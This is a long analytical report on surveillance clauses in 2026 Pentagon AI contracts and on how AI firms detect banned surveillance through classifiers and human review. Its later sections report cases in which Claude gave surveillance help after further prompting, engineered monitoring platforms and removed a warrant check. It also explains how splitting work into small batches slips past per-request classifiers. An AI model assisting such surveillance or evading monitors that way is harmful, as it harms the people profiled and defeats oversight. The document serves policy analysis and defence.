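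One problem with Amodei's argument about the law is that a company that refuses lawful work because the law is out of date puts its judgment in place of Congress's, and another company could do so for worse reasons. Still, Congress never clearly chose to let the military profile Americans from purchased data. The House voted to restrict purchases, and the Senate did not vote on the question. If a supplier declines the work in the meantime, Congress can still authorise it and the Pentagon can hire another supplier.

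### The missing definition

Wittes supported Anthropic's lawsuit but complained that the company's red line was unclear. He reasoned that because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, Anthropic must want to forbid some lawful mass surveillance, and it should have told the public which kinds. He considered two possible definitions. The first, a ban on unlawful surveillance, would add nothing to the Pentagon's terms. The second, a ban on intercepting communications without statutory authority, would let Claude work on collection under Section 702 but not under Executive Order 12333. The second is close to what Anthropic reportedly offered for FISA data, but it would not cover other intrusions, such as a giant DNA database or a collection of medical records.

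Anthropic's February statement partly answers the question, because its example of surveillance that the law allows is the government buying records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations. The statement does not specify whether 400 people are enough, whether a foreign student counts as "domestic", or whether Claude may search a purchased file for one named suspect. Anthropic's general policy has since become more explicit, but the company can still negotiate different terms with a government.

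The senior official who complained to Axios about grey areas therefore had a point. But the complaint is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account of the last day, in which the Pentagon asked Anthropic to delete the most specific phrase in the draft. By that account, the Pentagon could have accepted a vaguer ban, which would have left it more room for interpretation.

A tighter clause could have met some of the objections on both sides. It might have forbidden the Pentagon to use Claude on bulk data about people in the United States, purchased or not, to identify, profile or rank individuals without a stated legal basis for each. The security officer could still have looked for gaps at the secret base by examining where phones gather, but the analyst with 4,000 phones from the square could not have identified their owners without a legal basis for each. The two sides would still have had to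 agree on who checks the legal basis, and the Pentagon would probably have objected to Anthropic doing it.

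## The surveillance clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract

On 27 February 2026, a few hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, reproduces several paragraphs of the contract. OpenAI named three uses it would not support, including mass domestic surveillance. It claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

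Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) why the Pentagon had accepted limits it had just rejected. A likely reason is that the Pentagon can read most of the wording as a promise to obey the law, which it had never refused to do.

Neither side has released the full contract, and unpublished clauses could weaken or strengthen the published ones. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that OpenAI could not clarify anything without releasing the contract.

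### The first version and the amendment

The 28 February version of the contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. In intelligence work, any handling of private information had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose. The contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The Pentagon could use the system for domestic law enforcement only within legal limits, chiefly those of the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army as a police force.

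This wording forbade very little, because monitoring is constrained as soon as any rule limits it, even a rule that a supervisor must sign a form. Data for sale may not count as "private" either, since the Pentagon's own manual treats it as publicly available. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the wording left location, browsing and financial data from brokers available to collect. Fortune (2026) reported that Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, pointed to Executive Order 12333, under which agencies collect communications abroad that can include those of Americans.

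Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, and on 2 March Altman published two new sentences for the contract. According to Axios, the parties had not yet formally signed them. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, attributes the renegotiation to the backlash.

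The first new sentence opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including by buying or using commercial data about them.

| | 28 February | Added on 2 March |
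|---|---|---|
| People protected | U.S. persons | U.S. persons and nationals |
| Forbidden conduct | "unconstrained monitoring" | intentional domestic surveillance; deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring |
| Data | private information | any data, expressly including purchased "personal or identifiable information" |
| Laws named | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act, FISA, Executive Order 12333, Pentagon directives | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act, FISA |
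| Military intelligence agencies | no exclusion | excluded without a new agreement, according to OpenAI |

The amendment is an improvement, especially on purchased data, the issue on which the Anthropic talks had failed. Neither version contains the word "mass", so surveillance of one American is enough to break the new clause. The word "nationals" adds very few people, mainly those born in American Samoa, who are nationals but not citizens at birth. The clause does not cover a foreign student in Ohio, but the principles that OpenAI published in July do, so the company could decline to support surveillance of her. Unless another clause adopts those principles, however, the Pentagon could watch her without breaking its contract.

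OpenAI has published no contract wording for the exclusion of the NSA and similar agencies, only its own statement that the Department "affirmed" it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the contract contains the exclusion, because it would keep the models from agencies that analyse intelligence for the war in Iran. The Intercept notes that Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful but asks how it would work in a joint task force with NSA staff, or if the NSA asked another part of the military to run a search for it. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, has said she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards, so the exclusion may be temporary.

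### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

Lawyers disagree over the meaning of almost every important word in the amendment. If those words are all read narrowly, the ban does little to restrict the Pentagon.

The narrow reading of "intentionally" covers only a user who aims to watch Americans, while the broad reading also covers one who knows that the search will return information about them. Courts often interpret the word as meaning something between acting with purpose and with knowledge, so neither reading is absurd.

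Laperruque gives an example where the difference matters. U.S. Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% were Americans, the data covered 980,000 Americans. Suppose an officer asks a model to list every user who visited a certain town in Yemen. She is looking for foreign militants, so on the narrow reading she has not intentionally surveilled any American, even though she knew some would be on the list. The government reasons the same way about incidental collection under Section 702.

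Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition", because whether the Pentagon complies can depend on how it describes a task. The Pentagon still has a reasonable motive for wanting the word, since without it an officer could break the contract by having a model translate a foreign general's emails if one of them mentioned a cousin in Detroit.

AI agents make intention harder to establish because they choose their own intermediate steps. An officer might ask an agent to find out who supplies parts to a foreign drone factory, and the agent might go through the travel records of 300 American engineers without being asked to. A contract lawyer would struggle to say whose intention counted.

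Wording such as "knows or should expect that the results will identify people in the United States" would solve the first problem if the contract also required users to remove those people from the results. The contract could also treat every search by an agent as the act of the person who set the task.

### "Consistent with applicable laws"

On the narrow reading, this phrase limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. On the broad reading, it only confirms that the ban is consistent with existing law, and the ban also covers lawful surveillance.

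Courts usually prefer an interpretation that gives every clause some effect, which favours the broad reading. But if the ban covers even surveillance that the law allows, Army counterintelligence officers investigating a soldier suspected of selling secrets could not use OpenAI's model to go through the soldier's intercepted emails, even with a FISA court order. It is hard to believe that the Pentagon agreed to that.

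OpenAI's explanation also supports the narrow reading. In February, the company wrote that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract made explicit that "lawful use" did not cover it. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Tillipman concludes that the phrase leaves interpretation to the government, whereas Anthropic had sought limits it could enforce itself. EFF also objected to the phrase.

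If the law defines the ban, the parties must also agree on what the law is, and in March they apparently did not. When asked whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to obtain or analyse commercial data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Pentagon's lawyers had told Senator Wyden the opposite five years earlier.

The contract could resolve this by forbidding the listed uses "whether or not applicable law permits them" and adding an exception for a court order that names the person. The counterintelligence officers could then do their work, but the contract would still prohibit using a purchased file on a million people.

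### "The Department understands"

The second new sentence would be stronger if it said "this limitation prohibits", which would create a rule. Instead it says "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit", which records what one party thinks the rule means. A hostile lawyer could argue that the Pentagon is free to change its interpretation, or that the drafters chose the longer phrase because it was weaker. Carson has imagined a future general counsel making roughly this argument.

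The broad reading is more natural. Drafters use "for the avoidance of doubt" to fix the meaning of a term, and a department that has put its understanding in a signed contract would have trouble persuading a judge that it meant something else. The odd phrasing may be political. The Pentagon had said that no supplier would restrict lawful operations, and stating its own understanding lets it maintain that it conceded nothing. Replacing the statement of understanding with "This limitation prohibits" would remove the doubt but somewhat embarrass the Pentagon.

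### "Tracking" and "monitoring"

Carson gives the example of an analyst who asks a model which people went to a particular mosque in Tulsa and also booked a trip to New York. He says "tracking" and "monitoring" arguably require watching someone over time, which a single question about old data does not involve. "Surveillance" may not cover the question either if the word has its FISA meaning, which concerns acquiring information. On this narrow reading, the Pentagon could obtain a list of people who practise a particular religion, with their travel plans, without breaking the clause.

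The best answer to Carson is the word "use" in the same sentence. The parties extended the ban to the "procurement or use" of purchased data, and "use" would add almost nothing if only acquisition counted as surveillance, so some analysis must be covered. The Pentagon could reply that the use must still amount to tracking, and that one search does not.

Laperruque lists other cases the wording leaves open. The military might analyse movements across the strips of border land it has designated National Defense Areas, profile people who visited certain websites, or assess threats before sending troops into an American city. He notes that a court might treat working out where somebody has been as "tracking", but not calculating a social score from the same file.

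OpenAI's general usage policy is clearer because it forbids customers to monitor, aggregate or profile people's information. Senator Slotkin's bill also includes "profile". Either "aggregate" or "profile" would probably cover the mosque search. The contract could also include "any search, even a single one, that identifies people by their movements, beliefs or associations". Repeated searches need a rule too, because an analyst who runs the same search every morning is monitoring people even if each search is a separate request.

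### "Personal or identifiable information"

Under the narrow view, a phone location file is anonymous until somebody matches its advertising IDs to people, so a model could sort through it freely. The broad view gives "identifiable" its ordinary meaning, which covers the 4,000 phones from the protest because an analyst could match them to their owners. The White House budget office's standard definition for federal agencies similarly includes data that somebody could link to a person by combining it with other data. The published clause does not refer to that definition.

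Intelligence agencies also routinely replace Americans' names in their reports with labels, though officials can later ask for the names. A model that compared a thousand such reports might identify "U.S. person 1" from the remaining details. To cover both cases, the contract could define the term to include any data that someone could use to identify a person with reasonable effort, "whether or not anyone has yet done so".

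The reference to "commercially acquired" data raises a smaller question of whether the clause covers files that the Pentagon gets from other parts of the government. Carson doubts that the Pentagon would regard building dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases as surveillance. The word "including" suggests that purchased data is only one example, so tax or immigration files should be covered too. Adding "or obtained from any other source" would make this certain.

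### Does the contract freeze the law?

OpenAI answers some of these objections by pointing to protections outside the disputed sentences. One is that the contract refers to surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must follow current standards even if the government later loosens them. Mulligan wrote that OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

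Courts generally read the phrase the opposite way, as Howard and Versweyveld (2026) explain in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a requirement in savings banks' contracts to comply with "all applicable statutes" included later statutes. Parties who want to fix the law at a certain date normally add a freezing clause, which is common in international investment agreements, but the published paragraphs contain no such clause.

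The contract cites one text by its date, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons of 25 January 2023. Tillipman sees this as some support for OpenAI, though inconclusive without the rest of the contract. The contract doesn't date the surveillance laws in the same way. It mentions the "FISA Act of 1978", but 1978 is only the year Congress passed the act, and the original had no Section 702. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directives at any time, including the manual that defines when it has "collected" information.

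Howard and Versweyveld also argue that even an explicit freezing clause might not bind the government. They rely partly on *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which a couple lost the free lifetime rail passes they had accepted in settlement of their injuries, because Congress had since banned free passes. This seems less convincing for surveillance. The Mottleys' railroad could not keep its promise without breaking the new law. OpenAI fears that the law will become looser, and the Pentagon would break no law by not using one company's product for something Congress had newly allowed. In *Winstar*, too, the government was held liable for breaking its promises, although Congress remained free to change the rules.

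### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

OpenAI also relies on technical control. It runs the models on cloud servers rather than on the Pentagon's own devices, has "full discretion" over its safety stack, and does not supply models with the guardrails off. The company says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

Running the models only in the cloud mainly limits their use in weapons, because a drone that loses its connection cannot use a model on a distant server. Surveillance through purchased data takes place in a data centre anyway, so the restriction helps there only indirectly, by making every request pass through systems that OpenAI operates, including its classifiers.

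Tillipman asks which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks a use that the law allows. Suppose Pentagon lawyers approve the search for people who visited the mosque, and OpenAI's classifier rejects it. The company could argue that the Pentagon's permission is subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols" and that its classifier is one of them. The Pentagon could reply that a recently updated classifier is not well established, and that the same sentence of the contract refers to "operational requirements". A related paper, Tillipman (2026), argues that if the unpublished terms give OpenAI the final decision, its control may restrict the military more than the limits Anthropic requested.

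In his January 2026 memo demanding "any lawful use" language, however, Secretary Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this as covering refusals and filters as well as contract terms. She also quotes Altman telling staff that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The government could lose that willingness, and Altman expected at least one competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

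Outsiders also cannot judge how strong a safeguard OpenAI's cleared employees are. Biddle found a clause in the amended contract of 27 February that lets OpenAI's engineers work in combatant commands and help personnel use the system. These engineers would see what the military does with the models, but their job is to make the models work for the customer. The government released the same document with its "System Oversight" section completely blacked out.

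In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) described a more modest role for the company, stating that it does not oversee the government and should not. This is consistent with the February promise if OpenAI checks only how customers use its product and leaves others to judge whether their operations are legal. But the March clause makes the two harder to separate. To know whether an officer broke the ban on domestic surveillance, OpenAI would have to judge whether her search was intentional and perhaps whether it was legal.

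### Whether OpenAI could end the contract

OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". But under the ordinary rules for federal contracts, a contractor who believes the government has broken the contract must usually keep working and claim money afterwards. The July 2025 agreements were "other transactions", a type of deal for research and prototypes that falls outside those rules. Tillipman explains that the parties to such a deal have only the termination rights they negotiated. OpenAI has not published the termination rights it negotiated.

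A termination right would also be a clumsy way to enforce the clause. OpenAI would have to learn of a search on a classified network, conclude that it broke ambiguous wording, and withdraw the system from everyone, including people who use it for logistics. By then the search would be over. If a court later disagreed with OpenAI's reading of the clause, OpenAI might owe damages for ending the contract.

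The company would also have in mind that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to a *Washington Post* report that Tillipman cites, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

### The document that asked for "minimal refusal rates"

A contract document that emerged in September 2026 seemed to resolve Tillipman's question in the Pentagon's favour. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), it listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among the required deliverables and defined them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The document, which The Intercept had sued to obtain along with other papers, was a version of the contract numbered P00003. A separate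 paper signed by both sides records that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal.

OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in an earlier draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that "the final executed agreement does not include it". The Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. A few hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

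The evidence shows that the Pentagon asked for models that seldom refuse, but not that OpenAI agreed. The question remains open because the news site's request for documents excluded drafts, and none of the released documents was marked as one. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract. That does not rule out a contract that has since been replaced, but OpenAI's denial covers past contracts too. The corresponding section of the 27 February version is entirely blacked out.

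Even a signed promise of minimal refusals would not necessarily permit surveillance. A military model has to discuss bombs and targets that the public version of ChatGPT does not, and OpenAI could train it to do so while a separate classifier still blocked searches for Americans. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusals" probably meant "little or no safeguards". The effect of the promise depends on whether a blocked request counts as a refusal, and the released text does not define "refusal".

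### What Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. The public terms differ between companies, and outsiders know even less about the other companies' contracts than about OpenAI's.

Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for its model Grok in classified systems before OpenAI signed, as a defence official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). No surveillance limit in xAI's contract has become public.

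Google followed with its own Pentagon contract in April. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes the contract's wording as reported by The Information, a technology news site. The parties agree that the system "should not be used" to conduct mass surveillance inside the country or to run autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

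| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | all lawful purposes | any lawful government purpose | all lawful use |
| Surveillance wording | "shall not be intentionally used" | "should not be used" | none public |
| Safety settings | the company claims full discretion | the company adjusts them at the government's request | not public |
| Where the wording comes from | OpenAI's own excerpts | press reports | press reports |

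Google's clause is weaker than OpenAI's in almost every respect. It uses "should", which in contracts usually expresses a wish, rather than "shall", which usually expresses a duty. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the clause's wording "aspirational", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the clause would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as an official supervised it. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight", which has the same ambiguity.

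On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full terms and whether they were the same for every company. She also asked whether OpenAI's language had changed since February, and whether the contracts allowed "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". The last question bears directly on what "intentionally" means.

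### What a contract needs where a definition falls short

No definition can cover every search, so a contract also has to specify who decides unclear cases and what happens until they do. The paragraphs OpenAI has published do this badly or not at all. A stronger surveillance clause would have five parts.

1. *Defined terms.* The contract should define "surveillance" itself and not borrow a meaning from FISA. It could cover using the system to identify, locate, profile or rank people in the United States, through one search or many and with data from any source, without a written legal basis for each person. A short list of permitted examples would help as much as the definition. The list might include the court-ordered investigation of a soldier, and a security officer checking whether commercial data gives away a secret base.

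2. *Order of precedence.* One sentence should state that the surveillance clause overrides "all lawful purposes" wherever the two conflict. Another should state whether OpenAI breaks the contract if its safeguards block a lawful request. The Pentagon might accept blocking if the contract limited it to the defined surveillance uses and let a named official obtain a quick review, so that a faulty filter could not hold up an operation for a week.

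3. *A change-of-law rule.* Freezing the law at signing protects Americans if Congress loosens it but is useless if Congress tightens it. A better rule would apply whichever is stricter, the law on a stated date or the law on the day of the search. The contract should attach the Pentagon directives it relies on, because the department can amend those without asking Congress.

4. *Verification.* Somebody outside the team running the searches has to be able to see them. OpenAI's own staff could do this, but the Pentagon objects to a supplier judging its operations, and OpenAI says it should not oversee the government. The department's inspector general, who already investigates misconduct there, could read the logs and report violations to both parties. The contract would have to specify what the logs record, including the written legal basis, and how long the Pentagon keeps them.

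5. *Remedies.* OpenAI needs something milder than leaving. It could have the right to suspend one user or one kind of search while the rest of the system keeps running, with a ruling from an agreed arbitrator within days. The contract should also require the Pentagon to delete the results of a forbidden search, since money paid to OpenAI does nothing for the people on the list. A promise not to punish the company for invoking the clause would be sensible too, although a contract may not be able to stop a later Secretary from using powers that Congress gave him.

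## Detecting banned surveillance with classifiers and human review

AI companies can't enforce a contract clause or usage policy until they learn that a customer has broken it. They use both software and staff to look for violations. Software can usually identify what a request is about, but it can seldom determine whether the customer has a warrant or consent.

### How a company enforces a written rule

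When a customer the company knows nothing about sends the protest request to a commercial model, the request can go through up to five checks.

1. *Trained refusal.* During training, developers reward a model for declining forbidden requests. OpenAI teaches its reasoning models the text of its safety policies, so that they can work out how a rule applies to a request they have not met before.
2. *Classifiers.* Separate programs check the request, the answer, or both. In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company describes a two-stage arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out everything that might belong to the subject, including much that is harmless. A slower reasoning model then compares what they picked out with the policy. In some product launches this second stage and similar checks used up to 16% of all the computing power.
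3. *Account review.* Software or staff look at many of a customer's requests together. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company says it concentrates on patterns of behaviour because many prompts, such as a request to translate a text or modify some code, could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.
4. *Investigation.* Human investigators try to find out who the customer is and what the work is for. They compare accounts with each other and with public information, such as press reports about a surveillance firm.
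5. *Enforcement.* The company can restrict or close the account. Anthropic also closes accounts it can link to the same customer, adjusts its detection systems, and sometimes passes identifying details to other companies and to the authorities.

The second check has changed most in the past two years. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled as permitted or forbidden, and it is not given the policy. To extend its surveillance ban to purchased location data, a company would have to collect new examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, instead takes a written policy along with the text to judge, so a company can change the rule by editing a sentence of the policy. The model returns a verdict with its reasoning.

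*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small classifier that treats every rule as a yes-or-no question and returns a score. The operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm, and a lower threshold catches more violations but also causes more false alarms. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a model with a fast mode for filtering traffic and a slower mode that writes out its reasons for a human reviewer.

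A surveillance rule would have to be written as questions that such a classifier can answer. One suitable question is "Does the response name, locate or describe the politics of real people other than the user?", because the text usually contains that information. "Did those people consent?" is unsuitable because the text usually doesn't show whether they did.

### Accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic closed

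OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes a group of accounts that probably originated in China. The users had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a tool that would search posts on platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. According to the pitches, the findings went to Chinese authorities, including intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. One account also had ChatGPT debug what appeared to be the tool's code. The code mostly used a Llama model from Meta for the analysis, and OpenAI could not see whether anyone had run it.

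OpenAI linked the accounts partly because their users wrote in Chinese, were active during mainland Chinese office hours and appeared to type their prompts by hand. It closed the accounts.

OpenAI reported two similar cases in October 2025. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. The other wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people classed as high-risk and "Uyghur-related". Neither user asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring. The company closed both accounts but could not establish whether either system existed.

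Other users asked about particular people. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or organisers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help him plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but it did edit his status reports on wider efforts to silence critics. Those reports mentioned hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes a user who asked for a concept for a system to scrape "harmful" posts by "key persons" and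 send alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing data but did not explain how to collect it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the largest set of cases. It covers surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026 and includes an unusually frank account of what the safeguards missed.

| Who used Claude | What they asked for | What Claude did | Outcome |
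|---|---|---|---|
| a commercial vendor, apparently the Israeli-Singaporean firm S2T | sorting of social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and politics | classified posts in batches of about 25 | account closed in June, while the product was still a pilot |
| accounts tied to Chinese city police and state security | reports on petitioners, rights defenders and dissidents abroad | refused one report, then gave similar help after further prompting; in another case complied over many sessions | accounts closed |
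| two units tied to Iranian security agencies | analysis of 155,216 tweets; software that harvests people's identities | refused open requests for profiling, but not many of the requests for software | 16 accounts closed |
| a consultant probably working for Mali's state intelligence service | software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | did most of the engineering | account closed, but the platform does not depend on Claude |
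| an operation against Uyghurs in Syria, aligned with the Chinese government | profiles of people from over 100 WhatsApp groups; recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic | declined requests for covert interrogation and mass fake personas, but helped with much of the rest | accounts closed |

In the Chinese police case, one prompt produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) explains that this could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring of a person's movements and communications. In a separate operation, a Chinese office for religious affairs used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. The dossier templates had a space for leverage to use against each person. According to Anthropic, the office had once employed many teams of analysts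 and now produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

Claude refused most reliably when the user described the surveillance openly. It refused much less reliably when the user asked for software, because a programmer building a surveillance platform asks for the same things as one building a customer database.

The reports cannot show how much surveillance the companies miss, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and neither company publishes an estimate of the violations it did not find. Nearly all the operators worked for or alongside the governments of countries such as China and Iran, where the companies do not offer their services. The companies could therefore close the accounts without deciding what "mass" means or whether a warrant would have made a difference. A European police force with a commercial account and a plausible legal basis would be a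 much better test of the rules, but the cases described here do not include one.

### When each request looks harmless

The vendor that classified Iranian and Gulf users sent about 25 posts at a time. One such batch would look to a classifier much like a marketing firm checking what customers think of a new phone. At the same rate, sorting 4,000 marchers by politics, using one post from each, would take 160 requests, each covering only about 25 people.

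A company can see the scale only if it adds up the requests. It might flag any customer who asks for the identity or political views of more than 500 different people in a month, which would catch the marchers' case at the 21st batch. But the rule would also flag a polling firm, and it might flag a historian indexing the letters of a nineteenth-century parliament. The number of people is therefore poor evidence of wrongdoing, though it helps reviewers decide which accounts to open first.

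Counting also requires the company to keep some record of who was in earlier batches, so it can tell whether the 21st contains new people or the same 25 again. A list of everyone customers have profiled would be a tempting target for thieves. The company could store scrambled identifiers that allow matching without showing names, but someone with a list of likely names could often identify people by scrambling each one and checking for a match.

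This problem is worst for rules that use the word "mass", such as OpenAI's principles for governments or the ban Anthropic wanted in its Pentagon contract. Both companies' general policies forbid monitoring even one person without permission, so a classifier can in principle recognise a violation in a single request. Leaving out "mass" therefore makes a rule easier to enforce as well as stricter.

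Software projects are even harder to judge because the requests may contain no personal data. The Malian platform stored call records, captured voice traffic and recognised speakers across different SIM cards. An engineer at a phone company might ask for help with any of the first steps to fix a billing system, so the platform's purpose was clear only from the project as a whole.

### Authority and consent are outside the text

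A sociologist with consent forms and a ministry with a blacklist can send identically worded requests about a protest. Better classifiers won't separate these requests, because the text doesn't contain the information that distinguishes them.

Companies can give the classifier some context that the request itself lacks. OpenAI, for example, could attach the result of its approval process for police and intelligence agencies to the account, so that the classifier receives "approved for missing-person searches" along with the request. This works for a few hundred large customers, but for the rest the company has only what they choose to tell it.

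Customers sometimes reveal that they work for a state or lack legal authority. One operator told Claude to act as a senior analyst serving the Chinese government, and a user in the religious affairs case disclosed that he was an information security officer for the state. In Mali, the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. This was perhaps the clearest evidence in any of these cases, because asking to remove the legal check indicates that the user lacks legal authority. A classifier that reads code could look for the removal of such checks.

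When the text gives no such clue, the company has to choose a response that does limited damage if its guess is wrong. ChatGPT's answer about the petition in Mongolia is a fair example, because it gave the user information that anyone could have found with a search engine, so it mattered little whether he was a journalist or a policeman. The 500 words on data storage are harder to defend, because a system for watching "key persons" needs data storage, although any textbook would have been as helpful.

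### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company handles ten million requests, of which 100 break its surveillance rules. Its classifier catches 95 of the 100 violations but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests, or about 100,000. Only about one flagged request in a thousand is a real violation. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged request, finding the 95 violations takes more than 8,000 hours, roughly four people's work for a year.

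Suppose instead that the classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless requests. It then raises about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in twelve is real. A reviewer can check all the alarms in a little over two weeks. Cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 matters far more here than raising the catch rate from 95% to 99%, which would find four more violations.

A second stage can remove most false alarms. If a reasoning model reviews the first classifier's 100,000 alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones, about 86 real and 2,000 false alarms remain. Counting alarms by account can help even more. If the ten million requests come from 500,000 customers who send 20 each, and all 100 violations come from five of them, a 1% false alarm rate gives an honest customer about one chance in 730,000 of setting off the classifier five or more times. On average, fewer than one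 honest customer would do so, while all five violators almost certainly would.

That last result assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, but the same kinds of legitimate work trigger it repeatedly. A human rights group that compiles files on prison guards, or a reporter who studies leaked police records, might trigger it 15 times out of 20, and counting flags by account would move them to the top of the list. The false alarms that remain after every stage are likely to involve people who study or expose surveillance, so a human reviewer has to read these cases carefully before anyone closes an account.

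Experiments suggest that a model that only reads a written policy is far from achieving 0.01%. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's rules against things such as pornography, threats and intolerance, and a third settled their disagreements. They then gave the models the same rules. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke the rules. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.5, found 67% of those, and 55% of the posts it flagged were violations.

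These figures imply roughly 15 false alarms among some 970 harmless posts, a rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, ten million requests with 100 violations would produce 150,000 false alarms and 67 correct ones. Bluesky posts differ from chatbot requests, and a company could tune its classifier to flag less. But the 55% was that high only because one post in 37 broke the rules, and surveillance requests are presumably much rarer.

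Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of the policy the models received. Some runs included only a short description of each category, while others added the reasons behind the rules, the detailed instructions with their exceptions, or both. The detailed instructions made the most difference, roughly halving the share of posts that models flagged and improving the combined score for accuracy and coverage by up to 25%. A company that wants a classifier to enforce its surveillance ban should therefore write down exceptions, such as the parent of a six-year-old, rather than rely on the general principle. Llama Guard, a model built for safety classification, did much worse than the general model it was derived from, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap.

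Classifiers that accept written rules have done better in other tests. *Shieldstral* reports 91.3% on a set of fine-grained categories, using a measure that combines accuracy and coverage. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard beat its larger GPT-5 reasoning model when each had to apply several policies to a text and get every one right. We can't infer much from either result about false alarms when violations are as rare as one in 100,000, because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of violations than real traffic does.

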